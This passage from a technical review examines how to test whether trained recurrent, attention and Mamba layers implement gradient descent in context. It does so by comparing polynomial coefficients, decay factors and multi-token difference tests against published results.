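The regression task has the same problem. On the example tokens, y₁ and x₁²y₁ have a correlation of 0.80, so a network could have a slightly wrong coefficient on x₁²y₁ and partly make up for it with a term in y₁ alone. Terms from different examples also correlate, because they all predict the same answer. If all 36 coefficients of the gradient step are too large by δ, as they would be if η were too large, the expected loss per output rises by 88.8 δ². If the coefficients for six examples are too large by δ and those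 for the other six are too small by δ, the loss rises by only 16.8 δ², even though the coefficient vector has moved the same distance.

Orthogonal polynomials remove this ambiguity. They are combinations of monomials chosen so that the average product of any two over the data is zero. For uniform inputs with variance 1, the first four, scaled to have mean square 1, are

1, x, 1.12 (x² − 1), 1.27 (x³ − 1.8x).

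In this basis, the mean squared difference between two outputs is the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. On such data, x³ is mostly linear, with 84% of its mean square coming from its linear part, 1.8x. Gaussian inputs need a different basis, the Hermite polynomials, whose cubic member is proportional to x³ − 3x.

For several independent variables, one can multiply together orthogonal polynomials in each variable. In the regression task y depends on x, so these products are no longer orthogonal. Instead of constructing a new basis, one can compute the matrix G of average products of pairs of monomials over the data. If δ is the vector of coefficient differences, the mean squared output difference is δᵀGδ. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same matrix in constructing a transformer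 that computes the powers of x and fits a polynomial to its examples. The transformer's last layer multiplies by the inverse of this matrix to correct for correlations between the monomials, and the paper's error bounds assume that the matrix's eigenvalues are bounded away from zero.

The raw distance does not depend on how the data are distributed, so it suits comparisons outside the training range. It does depend on units. A change of units that doubles every token entry divides linear coefficients by two and cubic ones by eight. The weighted distance δᵀGδ measures how far the predictions differ on typical data. Both distances take seconds to compute, so there is little reason to report only one.

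### Taylor coefficients and regression coefficients

None of these choices changes the polynomial itself when the network is exactly polynomial. Once it contains an activation function such as tanh, there is no single polynomial to extract. A Taylor expansion matches the function's value and derivatives at one point, while regression minimises the average squared error over some distribution of inputs. The results can be far apart. For tanh(x), with x uniform and of variance 1:

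| Approximation | Coefficient on x | Coefficient on x³ | Value at x = √3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, degree 1 | 1 | – | 1.73 |
| Taylor, degree 3 | 1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Regression, degree 1 | 0.67 | – | 1.16 |
| Regression, degree 3 | 0.90 | −0.13 | 0.89 |

The true value at √3, the edge of the data, is 0.94. Adding more Taylor terms would not help there, because the series for tanh converges only for |x| below π/2 ≈ 1.57. Regression does better, but adding x³ to it raises the coefficient on x from 0.67 to 0.90, because x and x³ are correlated. With orthogonal polynomials, that coefficient would stay at 0.67.

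Taylor coefficients describe the network's behaviour for small inputs, while regression coefficients describe it on the chosen data. A mismatch of a third between a network's coefficient and the reference may therefore come only from the choice of method. Anyone who reports a match for such a network should state the method, the input distribution and the share of the variance that the polynomial explains.

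Both approaches exist as published methods for networks that have already been trained. Morala and colleagues replace each activation function of a multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network, with its Taylor polynomial around zero and work through the layers in order. The R package *nn2poly* (2024) implements the method and uses the coefficients to show how variables interact. Each layer multiplies the polynomial's degree by the order of the Taylor expansion, so three hidden layers with third-order expansions reach degree 27, which for six variables means 1.1 million coefficients. To keep the computation feasible, Morala and colleagues impose constraints during training, but this doesn't help with a network that was already trained without them.

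Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, assume Gaussian inputs and calculate the least-squares polynomial directly from the weights of a network with one hidden layer, without sampling any data. The linear case uses the fact that the regression slope under a Gaussian distribution equals the function's average derivative (Stein's lemma). For tanh and a standard Gaussian input, that average is about 0.61. The lemma is specific to Gaussian inputs, and for the uniform distribution in the table, the average derivative is 0.54 but the regression slope is 0.67. For higher degrees, they solve an ordinary regression with each monomial as a separate feature, calculating all the necessary averages in closed form or as one-dimensional integrals.

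They state that the inputs must follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians, and that degree two is the highest feasible degree for the widths of modern networks. Even small images with 784 pixels have 307,720 quadratic features, whose covariance matrix has 95 billion entries. They therefore calculated the quadratic fit for standard Gaussian inputs, where the matrix is diagonal, and then adjusted it on samples. The degree limit comes from the number of variables, so degree three or four is feasible for a token with six variables. This matters because the gradient step has degree three, which a limit of two would rule out.

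Their quadratic polynomials explained over 95% of the variance in an image classifier's outputs, which was enough for their purposes. They used the linear approximation to find four directions in the images, and the original network's accuracy fell below 50% when they removed them, so the approximation had picked out features the network relied on. The quadratic fit would be too coarse for a coefficient comparison, because 5% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of 22% of the output's size.

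### Sigmoid gates

Many recurrent networks put a sigmoid function σ in one branch of each gate, so that a neuron computes σ(u)·v instead of u·v. Near zero, σ(u) is approximately ½ + u/4. Zucchet and colleagues describe how such a gate can imitate a pure product. One neuron uses small weights for u and compensates with large weights for v, a second neuron has u = 0 and so computes v/2, and a later linear stage subtracts the two. With a scale factor ε for the small weights, the result is

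(4/ε) [σ(εu) − ½] v ≈ uv − ε²u³v/12.

For ε = 0.1 and u = √3, the product comes out 0.25% too small. For ε = 1 the shortfall is 19%.

This construction shows what a sigmoid network could do, but training may well find a different solution. LSTMs and GRUs, two older recurrent designs, combine sigmoid gates with tanh. Before using a Taylor polynomial to describe any of these networks, one should record how large the sigmoids' inputs become on real sequences. If they stay within a few tenths of zero, a low-degree polynomial is a fair description. If they reach 2 or 3, the gates behave partly like switches, and the coefficients at zero are of little use for understanding the network's predictions.

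### Softmax attention

Softmax attention can also operate in a regime where the first-order expansion is accurate, and in one well-studied case training leads there. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained single attention layers with softmax on sequences of 40 noisy examples with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs. Whatever the number of heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism), the weights of each head came down to two numbers, ω and μ. The output of one head is

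μ Σᵢ yᵢ exp(ω xᵢ·x_query) / Σⱼ exp(ω xⱼ·x_query).

This is μ times a weighted average of the example outputs, with more weight on examples whose inputs resemble the query. Statisticians call such an average a kernel regressor. With a single head, ω settled at about 0.52. Here xᵢ·x_query typically has a size of about √5 ≈ 2.2, so the exponents are around 1.2 in size, too large for a first-order expansion to be accurate.

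With two heads, training found a different solution. One head had ω ≈ 0.13 and μ ≈ 3.5, and the other had the same numbers with the opposite signs. Typical exponents were now about 0.3. To first order in ω, each head's output is

μȳ + (μω/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·x_query,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the n examples. Adding the two heads cancels μȳ, because the μs have opposite signs, and doubles the second part, because μω is the same for both. What remains is one gradient step on inputs from which the average has been subtracted. The second-order terms cancel too, which makes the approximation better than the size of the exponents would suggest.

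The factor 2μω is 2 × 3.5 × 0.13 = 0.91, close to the 0.88 that the theory of He and colleagues predicts. Rounding ω to two digits could account for the difference. A model with four heads learned the same predictor. One of its heads became inactive, and two others together performed the function of the negative head.

Subtracting x̄ introduces monomials that combine the output of one example with the input of another, which a plain gradient step never has. Each has a coefficient only 1/40 as large as η, but there are 1,560 such pairs of examples. Together they move the first-order polynomial away from the plain step with the same η by 0.16 times the length of the plain step's coefficient vector. The coefficients therefore distinguish the two versions of gradient descent, even though the trained network's loss curve coincides with both in the results of He and colleagues.

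The instantaneous function fails for this layer because, with a single example in the context, the softmax gives that example a weight of 1 in both heads, and the output is μy − μy = 0 for every query. One has to expand the function of several tokens instead. The division inside the softmax also makes the effective step size 0.88/n for any number of examples n, whereas the coefficients of linear attention are the same for every length. Consistent with this, He et al. found that their softmax layers kept improving on sequences longer than those in training.

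### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation is harder to approximate because it divides by the standard deviation, which can be zero. It maps both (1, −1) and (0.001, −0.001) to (1, −1). At (0, 0) it is undefined (software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero), so it has no useful Taylor expansion there. Least squares has the same problem. If all the examples lie on y = 2x, the fitted slope stays at 2 as they approach the origin, but is no longer determined once they all reach it.

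A remaining option is regression on a list of candidate terms that includes ratios. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, did this for the two-layer linear-attention network in which layer normalisation supplies the division. The task has scalar inputs and a line with an intercept. If V is the variance of the example inputs and C their covariance with the outputs, the least-squares prediction at a query u is

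ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄).

Hagiwara fitted the trained network's output with a constant and nine terms. On 1,000 new sequences, the fit explained 99.997% of the variance. The coefficients on ȳ, (C/V)u and (C/V)x̄ were 1.0003, 1.0004 and −1.0027, compared with 1, 1 and −1 in the formula. No other coefficient exceeded 0.018 in absolute value.

This is weaker evidence than the same agreement would be for a polynomial network. Hagiwara had trained the network with the least-squares prediction as its target, and its average squared error was 0.000058. Any network that accurate would give nearly the same coefficients, whatever it did internally. The list of terms was also chosen partly by trial, to improve one of the fits, whereas the 210 monomials of a gated network are a complete list. Four steps of gradient descent, with the best of five step sizes, had an error of 0.000061, so accuracy alone could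 not have distinguished the two algorithms. Hagiwara doubts that a two-layer network could carry out four such steps, but this doubt rests on an argument about capacity rather than a measurement.

The better evidence comes from inside the network. If layer normalisation performs the division by V, the reciprocal of the standard deviation it divides by should correlate with 1/V across sequences. In the run that Hagiwara analysed, the correlation was 0.97. But it was above 0.9 in only two of ten runs, and some of the others were nearly as accurate, including one with a correlation of 0.46 and an error of 0.00009.

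*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) describes an earlier version of the experiment, which found the same pattern with a network whose attention sums also included the query token. Two of ten runs had correlations above 0.9, but the most accurate run's correlation was 0.51. In the analysed run, the most important cell of the last layer closely followed the least-squares formula, apart from its sign, but the network's full output differed somewhat from that cell's output. Hagiwara concluded that the network "mainly" used the closed-form solution and corrected the remaining error by some further mechanism. The later experiment excluded the query from the sums and reduced the error of the analysed run from 0.00072 to 0.000058. How the runs with low correlations find the least-squares line is still unknown.

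## Checking how the network combines tokens over time

Because the instantaneous function uses one token as both example and query, it cannot show which factors of a monomial the network stored and which it took from the current token. Take d = 1 and compare two functions of a sequence, where the sums include the current token and "now" marks that token's entries:

F₁ = η (Σ yx) · x_now,
F₂ = η (Σ x²) · y_now.

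F₁ and F₂ both equal η x²y on a single token. F₁ is the gradient step. F₂ multiplies its stored sum by y_now, which is zero in a query token, so it predicts zero for every query. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and η = 0.1, F₁ gives 3 and F₂ gives 0. A network that computed F₂ would therefore match the reference polynomial exactly on a single token, but its predictions would be no better than those of a network that always outputs zero.

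The ambiguity can also produce a false mismatch. A network that computes F₁ + ½F₂ makes the same prediction as the gradient step at every query, but its coefficient on x²y is 1.5η. Since the loss covers only queries, removing the F₂ part would not lower it.

The gated network has more than these two options because it multiplies pairs of neurons. Each neuron can be a memory or a query neuron, and x²y can be split into either yx and x or x² and y. This gives seven sequence functions with the same instantaneous function. The table omits the factor η from the first and last columns. The last column shows the result of a two-token test explained below.

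| Sequence function | Prediction in the example | Two-token difference |
|---|---|---|
| (Σ yx) · x_now | 3 | y_a x_a x_b |
| (Σ x²) · y_now | 0 | x_a² y_b |
| (Σ y) · x²_now | 5.4 | y_a x_b² |
| (Σ x) · (yx)_now | 0 | x_a y_b x_b |
| (Σ yx)(Σ x) | 6 | y_a x_a x_b + x_a y_b x_b |
| (Σ x²)(Σ y) | 8.4 | x_a² y_b + y_a x_b² |
| (x²y)_now | 0 | 0 |

The fifth function even hits the right answer, 6, by accident.

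### Decay factors and linear recovery

To address the ambiguity, Zucchet and colleagues first checked that only recurrent neurons with λ = 0 or λ = 1 influence the output. If so, the state contains only sums over all tokens so far and functions of the current token, so the order of the stored examples cannot matter.

This check needs a tolerance because the networks were trained with λ written as exp(−exp(ν)), which approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. The right tolerance depends on the length of the sequence. With λ = 0.999, an example keeps 98.8% of its weight after 12 tokens but only 37% after 1,000.

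The decay factors alone are weak evidence of which algorithm a network runs. In an associative-recall task, where the network has to return the y previously paired with a given x, Zucchet and colleagues found a gated network that also used neurons with λ = 1 and λ = 0. Unlike linear attention, it stored a number for each x and computed the negative squared difference between the stored numbers and the current one.

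The second check, linear recovery, uses two linear regressions. The first predicts the key-value products from the memory neurons, and the second predicts the queries from the query neurons. For the gradient step, the products are yᵢxⱼ and the queries are the entries of x. Memory neurons add up their inputs, so a linear formula that recovers the products for each token also recovers their sum over a sequence. If both fits are exact, the state contains Σ y xᵀ and the current x.

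The memory neurons may also hold other terms. Suppose one neuron holds yx + x² and another holds x². Subtracting them recovers yx, but the output stage could still use x². To rule this out, one can reverse the regression and predict each neuron from the products, or expand each neuron's polynomial. Sometimes counting is enough. If the pruned network has nine memory neurons and all nine products yᵢxⱼ are recoverable from them, the linear map between the two sets is invertible, so the neurons hold only the products.

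Once we know what each neuron holds, we can infer much more from the instantaneous polynomial. Multiplying a memory neuron by a query neuron gives a term of degree three, while two memory neurons give degree four and two query neurons give degree two. The term η x₁²y₁ can therefore come only from (Σ y₁x₁) · x₁,now. F₂ is impossible because no neuron holds x² or y by itself. For d = 1, this determines the whole sequence function, because the two neurons form three products and each product gives a different monomial.

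For d ≥ 2 there is a gap. The function

(Σ y₁x₁) · x₂,now − (Σ y₁x₂) · x₁,now

is zero on any single token, because both halves equal y₁x₁x₂. A network could contain any multiple of it without a trace in the instantaneous function. The same goes for (Σ y₁x₁)(Σ y₂x₂) − (Σ y₁x₂)(Σ y₂x₁). With three-dimensional x and y, the 12 neurons form 78 products, counting squares, and the coefficients of these products have 78 degrees of freedom for each output. The instantaneous polynomial fixes 60 of them, which leaves 18 that it cannot detect.

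Someone with access to the weights can close the gap by reading the matrix K, which lists how strongly each pair of neurons contributes to an output. The loss also limits the gap, but only loosely. In the regression task with n = 12, adding c times the first of these functions to an optimal network raises the expected loss by 59.2 c². A network whose loss is within 1% of the optimum can therefore still have c = 0.004, which is 6% of η*.

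### The two-token test

A more direct remedy is to run the network on two tokens. Start from an empty state, feed a token a and then a token b, and call the output after the second one F(a, b). Then replace a, b or both by a zero token, and compute

Δ = F(a, b) − F(a, 0) − F(0, b) + F(0, 0).

In a zero token, x and y are zero but the constant entry stays at 1. Replacing a token instead of deleting it also keeps the other token in its position. Every term that involves only a or only b cancels, so Δ contains only the terms that involve both.

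For one gradient step, F(a, b) = η (y_a x_a + y_b x_b)·x_b and F(0, b) = η y_b x_b·x_b, while the other two outputs are zero. Hence

Δ = η y_a x_a·x_b.

With a = (1, 2), b = (3, 5) and η = 0.1, the outputs are 5.1 and 4.5, and Δ = 0.6 = 0.1 × 2 × 1 × 3. The impostor F₂ outputs 5.0 and 4.5, so its Δ is 0.5. All seven functions in the table have different values of Δ.

A test of the whole function needs a nonzero y_b, because F₂ is again undetectable when y_b = 0, as in a real query. Setting y_b = 0 is fine if only predictions on the task matter. The inputs x_a and x_b should also point in different directions. The function that the one-token polynomial failed to detect gives Δ = y_a1 (x_a1 x_b2 − x_a2 x_b1), where the second subscript is the coordinate, and this is zero when the inputs are parallel.

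A few random pairs will catch a gross error. With the weights one can do better and expand Δ exactly. After the two tokens the state is λ ⊙ g_in(a) + g_in(b), and the output is a quadratic form in the state with matrix K, so

Δ = [λ ⊙ (g_in(a) − g_in(0))]ᵀ (K + Kᵀ) [g_in(b) − g_in(0)].

Each bracket contains at most 27 monomials of degree one or two in six variables, so each output has 27 × 27 = 729 possible coefficients. For the first output of the gradient step, the coefficients on y_a1 x_aj x_bj for j = 1, 2, 3 equal η, and the other 726 are zero. This comparison is stricter than the one with 210 coefficients and takes hardly any more work.

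The same test measures decay when k zero tokens separate a and b. If memory neurons with decay factor λ store the products, Δ becomes η λᵏ⁺¹ y_a x_a·x_b, so it stays constant in k only when λ = 1. Comparing F(0, b) with the output for b alone can show whether a memory neuron counts tokens, as it does if it receives the constant entry. Δ does not detect this because the count is the same in all four runs.

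### Three tokens and interactions between examples

In one gradient step the examples contribute independently. Each adds its own yᵢxᵢ to the stored sum, whatever the others are. To test this, feed two examples a and b followed by a third token c, and take the difference over the examples alone:

D = F(a, b, c) − F(a, 0, c) − F(0, b, c) + F(0, 0, c).

For one gradient step, D is zero for every choice of tokens. Other procedures that use the same data give other values. In the table, a and b are the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), c is the query 3, and η = 0.1.

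| Procedure | Prediction | D |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 3 | 0 |
| The same with λ = 0.7 | 1.97 | 0 |
| 0.1 (Σ yx)(Σ x) | 6 | 1.2 |
| Online gradient descent | 2.76 | −0.24 |
| Two gradient steps | 4.5 | −0.48 |
| Least squares | 6 | −6 |

Online gradient descent here takes one step per example, each time correcting the current prediction error. After the first example the slope is 0.2. For the second example it predicts 0.4 where the label is 4, so the slope moves by 0.1 × 3.6 × 2 to 0.92. The second example contributes less because the first has reduced the error it corrects. Least squares is the extreme case, because either example alone determines the slope and the other adds nothing. It makes the same prediction as the accidental function in the third row, but the values of D have opposite signs.

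If every active neuron in a gated network has a decay factor λ of 0 or 1, the network's behavior on sequences of one, two and three tokens determines the function it computes at every length. This is because the output multiplies only two neurons, so each term involves at most two tokens. This does not hold for decay factors between 0 and 1, or for networks whose decay depends on the input.

Input-dependent decay is common in modern recurrent architectures. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, analyse gated linear attention, which multiplies the stored value-key matrix by a gate G(z) at each new token z before adding that token's product. They prove that, with suitable projections, one layer performs a weighted, preconditioned gradient step. In the simplest case the gate is a single number g(z), and an example's weight is the product of the gates of all later tokens,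 including the query. With equal scaling of all coordinates, the three-token difference is then

D = η g(c) (g(b) − g(0)) y_a x_a·x_c.

It is zero for all tokens only if the gate is the same for every b or the network ignores the first example. A single-token test misses both such a gate and fixed decay.

Input-dependent weights help when the examples in a sequence come from different tasks and some are more relevant to the query than others. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues trained gated layers on such mixtures and found that the layers performed strictly worse without delimiter tokens marking where one task ended and the next began. In the regression task here, all examples share one W, so input-dependent weights don't offer this advantage.

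### Decay in a trained Mamba layer

Decay that does not depend on the input leaves D at zero but makes an example's weight depend on its position. The Mamba layer of Jiang and colleagues is a worked case, with weights that follow from the recurrence in a few steps. The paper's main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The inputs and the task weights are standard Gaussian, the output is a single number, and the labels have no noise.
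- The fixed decay rate is (ln 2)/N for every token, where N is the number of examples.
- The weights of the input and output projections start from random Gaussian values and their biases from zero, and they follow gradient descent on the exact expected loss with a small learning rate.
- The state dimension grows at least roughly as d², and N at least in proportion to d.

The relevant part of the state is the channel that carries y. At each token it changes as

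h ← αh + (1 − α) y W_B z, with α = 2^(−1/N),

where W_B is the input projection. The newest example enters with factor 1 − α. Each later token, including the query, multiplies it by α. An example that stands i places before the last one therefore ends up with the factor (1 − α)αⁱ⁺¹. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the random initial weights, training brings the product of the two projections to a multiple β of the identity on the x part and removes the rest. The prediction is then

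ŷ = Σᵢ (1 − α) αⁱ⁺¹ β y_{N−i} x_{N−i}·x_query, with i running from 0 to N − 1.

The ratio of the oldest weight to the newest is exactly α^(N−1) = 2^(−(N−1)/N), or roughly one half. For N = 50 and d = 4, the weights fall from 0.0249 for the newest example to 0.0126 for the oldest, whereas one optimal gradient step gives every example a weight of 1/55 ≈ 0.0182. On a sequence of 200 examples, the same trained layer would give the first example about one sixteenth the weight of the last.

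Jiang and colleagues describe this as a variant of online gradient descent, because the update, after projection, can be rewritten as h ← h + (1 − α)(βyx − h). The label fits only loosely, because online gradient descent on the squared error would use (y − h·x)x, which contains the current prediction error, while βyx does not depend on the layer's prediction. The paper calls βyx a "pseudo-gradient". The three-token test distinguishes the two, because D is zero for the Mamba layer but generally nonzero for true online gradient descent. By that test, the trained layer is closer to a single gradient step with unequal weights.

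The experiments support the theorem. With d = 4, N = 50 and a state dimension of 80, Jiang and colleagues trained the layer on 3,000 sequences and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The product of the projections became nearly diagonal, and the state turned towards the true weight vector as more examples arrived. They also did ten runs for each length tested, with N from 4 to 80, and the loss followed the exact theoretical value. For N = 50 that value is 0.188, well below the theorem's upper bound of 0.6.

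To test the assumption that the decay does not depend on the input, Jiang and colleagues randomly initialized the vector that would make it input-dependent and trained it. The vector's length fell from 0.89 to 0.18 over 80 epochs, mostly early on, and had nearly levelled off by the end. They interpreted this as convergence to zero. A small nonzero vector would still produce some interaction between examples, which the three-token test could measure.

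The loss reveals very little of the decay. With weights ωᵢ and the best overall scale, the expected loss in this setting is

½ d(d + 1)/(m + d + 1), where m = (Σ ωᵢ)²/Σ ωᵢ².

The number m is an effective number of examples, equal to N when all the weights are equal. With Mamba's weights, 50 examples count as 48.1, and for long sequences the reduction settles at about 4%. This agrees with the losses Jiang and colleagues report for d = 10. Mamba's loss is 2.667 at N = 10 and 0.702 at N = 70, compared with 2.619 and 0.679 for the best linear attention layer. A twofold difference between the weights of the first and last examples raises the loss by at most about 4%.

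### Whether training would remove the decay

A recurrent layer's state does not have to decay. *State-Space Models Can Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (Sushma, Tian and colleagues, 2024) constructs a state-space layer, from the same family as Mamba, that multiplies its state by the identity and so accumulates the gradient over all examples with equal weight. The examples also don't interact, because each new gradient term uses the prediction error of the initial weights, which stay fixed as examples arrive. A layer of this kind trained from random weights on one-dimensional regression reached the same loss as the constructed one.

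Equal weights are best when only the final query counts and all examples share one task. If training instead scores the prediction at every position, one set of weights has to serve the whole sequence, although the best weight on each example is large early on, when there are few examples, and small later. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, prove that exponential decay is then the best compromise, to leading order, among all weightings that depend only on how long ago an example appeared. For three-dimensional Gaussian inputs of variance 1, task weights of variance 1/3, negligible noise and 100 positions, their formula gives a decay factor of about 0.95, which halves an example's weight roughly every 14 tokens. A well-trained network in such a setting should therefore show decay, and the test should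 compare it with a decayed sum.

Decay can also be left over from the start of training. *On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trainable decay rate in a simplified Mamba-like model stayed close to its initial value when the task was to retrieve one label from a long context. Arda and colleagues trained single-layer models on two filtering tasks, one best solved with equal weights and the other with exponentially decaying weights, and estimated the learned weights from the models' predictions. On both tasks, the transformer learned flatter weights and Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, learned decaying ones. Starting each model near the opposite solution largely closed the gap in performance, so both architectures could represent either weighting.

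None of this establishes how Jiang and colleagues' layer would have behaved with a trainable decay rate. Equal weights would lower its loss only slightly, so training would push it towards them only weakly, and a layer that started with decay might well keep some of it. The decay factors of a trained network are therefore worth measuring even where they should in theory be 1.

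## The published test on gated recurrent networks

Zucchet and colleagues compared coefficients in two experiments. In the first, they trained a gated network to copy a linear attention layer whose weights they had drawn, so they knew which polynomial to expect. This was a control, because a match on an unknown function would mean little if the comparison had failed on a known one. In the second, the network learned regression without a teacher, and they compared its coefficients with those of one optimal gradient step.

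### Imitating a known attention layer

The teacher was a single linear attention layer with random normal weights and tokens of length m = 4 (d = 4 in the paper). The student had 100 recurrent neurons and 100 output-gating neurons. It trained on sequences of 32 tokens, 64 sequences at a time, for about 780,000 steps, with no sequence repeated. Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, acted on everything except the decay factors λ. Each λ is written as exp(−exp(ν)), so shrinking ν towards zero would pull λ towards 1/e ≈ 0.37.

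Many weights went to zero during training. That allowed Zucchet and colleagues to remove 86 of the 100 recurrent neurons and 87 of the 100 output-gating neurons without changing the function. Ten memory neurons and four query neurons remained, with decay factors of 1 and 0. Ten is also the number of memory neurons in the compact version of their construction, m(m + 1)/2. They report four measurements:

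| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss | 4.97 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Recovery error for the value-key products | 4.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Recovery error for the queries | 2.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Polynomial distance | 3.73 × 10⁻⁴ |

A recovery error is the share of the variance that the linear regression on the neurons leaves unexplained (one minus R²).

The two small recovery errors show that the student kept enough information to compute attention, but they leave open whether it computed this teacher's version. Four variables have exactly ten monomials of degree two (four squares and six mixed products), and the ten memory neurons received only terms of degree two. If those ten functions are linearly independent, a linear formula can recover any quadratic function of the token from them, including the value-key products of a different attention layer. Likewise, if the functions of the four query neurons are linearly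 independent, a linear formula can recover any linear function of the token from them. The check would be more demanding in the regression task, because the nine products yᵢxⱼ are only some of the 21 quadratic monomials in six variables.

The polynomial distance measures how far the student is from this particular teacher. Four variables have 70 monomials up to degree four, and the attention layer uses only the 20 of degree three, so the student could have had nonzero coefficients on the other 50. Zucchet and colleagues compared all 70 coefficients for each of the four outputs and averaged the distances. They call the distance normalised but don't give the divisor. If they divided by the length of the teacher's coefficient vector, the student's coefficients differed from the teacher's by an average of about 0.04% of that length.

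A single-token polynomial still cannot determine the whole sequence function. The 14 neurons form 105 products, counting squares, and the polynomial fixes only 65 degrees of freedom for each output. Here the loss constrains the remaining 40. A perfect student would have zero loss, so any discrepancy that appears only on longer sequences adds directly to the loss. Since the loss is 5 × 10⁻⁸, any such discrepancy must be very small. In regression, the loss limits these discrepancies only loosely.

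Someone searching the student's output-gating neurons for a textbook matrix-vector product would not have found one. Of the 13 output-gating neurons that remained, ten fitted the construction. The other three can merge into a single neuron of the expected form, because their combined contribution was the same for all four outputs, up to scale.

That makes 11 effective multiplications, whereas multiplying a 4 × 4 matrix by a vector normally takes 16. The saving is possible because the stored matrix can be made symmetric. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c) and a query (p, r), the two outputs are

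ap + br = b(p + r) + (a − b)p,
bp + cr = b(p + r) + (c − b)r.

Both share the product b(p + r), so they need only three multiplications instead of four. The same trick reduces the number of multiplications from 16 to 10 in the 4 × 4 case, one fewer than the student used.

### How large the network has to be

A student with barely enough neurons to represent the teacher's function did not find it. With tokens of length six, Zucchet and colleagues found that the student needed about twice as many neurons as the function requires. The compact construction uses 21 memory neurons and 6 query neurons at this length, so if they meant twice that total, the student needed around 54.

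A mismatch in a small network is therefore ambiguous, because the network may run another algorithm or training may have failed to find a solution that the architecture can represent. Retraining at two or three times the size takes little compute and can show which explanation is right.

Regression needed much smaller networks at the same token length, because one gradient step leaves most entries of the value-key matrix at zero. For this series, though, the paper plots only how much the network's loss exceeds the gradient step's. The runs show that small networks can predict about as well as the gradient step, but loss is a poor guide to the coefficients on this task, so it would be good to have their coefficients too.

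### The regression network

The main regression experiment used n = 12 examples, three inputs, three outputs and 80 recurrent neurons. Training took 300,000 steps with otherwise the same optimiser settings, and Zucchet and colleagues repeated it with four random seeds. For the first output they report:

| | Trained network | One optimal gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on x₁²y₁ | 0.0681 ± 0.00009 | 0.0676 |
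| Coefficient on x₂²y₁ | 0.0682 ± 0.00006 | 0.0676 |
| Coefficient on x₃²y₁ | 0.0682 ± 0.00006 | 0.0676 |
| Residual norm | 0.00135 ± 0.0002 (disputed, see below) | 0 |
| Loss | 0.0945 | 0.0947 |

The network's three coefficients are within 1% of the reference coefficient, 0.0676, and within about 0.2% of one another, although the architecture does not force them to be equal. The reference coefficient was not fitted to the network, and no teacher supplied it during training.

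They are also precise enough to distinguish the uniform inputs that the network saw from Gaussian ones, which would call for 0.0625.

The remaining excess of 0.8 to 0.9% is six to eleven times as large as the reported spread, so it looks like a consistent deviation rather than an accident of one training run. The network's measured loss is lower than the gradient step's only because of sampling error, since the network's expected loss cannot be below 0.0946.

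The residual norm is less certain than the other figures. It is 0.00135 in text copies of the first version of the paper, which Zucchet and colleagues posted in September 2023, but 0.00635 in a copy of the February 2024 revision. The reference vector has a length of √3 × 0.0676 = 0.117, so the residual terms amount to 1.2% of it in one case and 5.4% in the other. The smaller figure is probably correct, because the table with the larger one contains stray 6s elsewhere, which suggests a conversion error. This is only a guess, but the paper's public TeX source could settle it.

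Either way, this match is looser than the one in the imitation experiment. The residual norm and the excess on the three main coefficients combine to give an overall distance of about 1.5% of the reference length, or 5.5% with the larger figure. If the normalisation is the same, even 1.5% is nearly forty times the student's distance from its teacher.

The published evidence also has a gap. Zucchet and colleagues support their claim about the regression network with the loss and the polynomial. The decay factors and recovery errors they describe come from the imitation experiment, and one cannot detect decay from the instantaneous polynomial alone.

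The loss and the polynomial together provide considerable information about the decay factors. If all the memory neurons had λ = 0.95 and training had optimized every other weight, the first example would count 57% as much as the last. To compensate, the network would need a larger overall multiplier, which would raise the instantaneous coefficients from 0.068 to 0.092. The loss would be 0.0970. Both numbers are far from those of the trained network, so its decay factors must be much closer to 1 than 0.95 is. Reporting the decay factors directly would still be better and would take one line.

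### Associative recall

The same kind of network learned something other than attention on associative recall. It received eight pairs of symbols (x, y), then one x again, and had to return the matching y. Zucchet and colleagues encoded each symbol as a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. No symbol belonged to more than one pair.

Linear attention can solve this task by storing Σ y xᵀ and multiplying it by the query, as in a gradient step with η = 1. The gated network could have done the same, but it learned a method that needs fewer neurons. Each possible answer y had one memory neuron, which stored a number identifying the x paired with it. A single query neuron held the number for the current x. The output gating then scored each answer by the negative squared difference between its stored number and the current one, and the network chose the answer with the highest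 score.

For example, suppose the symbols a, b and c are numbered 1, 2 and 3. The sequence pairs a with p, b with q and c with r, and the query is b.

| Answer | Stored number | Score in the gated network | Score with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| q | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| r | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Both methods choose q. For eight pairs, the trained solution needs nine recurrent neurons, while laying out attention directly for this task needs 64 memory neurons and eight query neurons.

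The coefficients would reveal the difference at once. Writing s for the stored number and c for the current one, the score is

−(s − c)² = 2sc − s² − c².

A stored number is the product of an entry of x and an entry of y, so it has degree two in the token, and the current number has degree one. The term 2sc has degree three and resembles attention because it multiplies a stored number by a current one. The other two terms have degrees four and two, and linear attention has no terms of either degree.

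The two methods also give different answers on some sequences that were not in the training data. Suppose a and c are both paired with p, and b with q. The memory neuron for p adds its inputs to get 1 + 3 = 4. When the query is a, p scores −(4 − 1)² = −9, below the −1 for q, so the network gives the wrong answer. Attention gives p a score of 1 and answers correctly.

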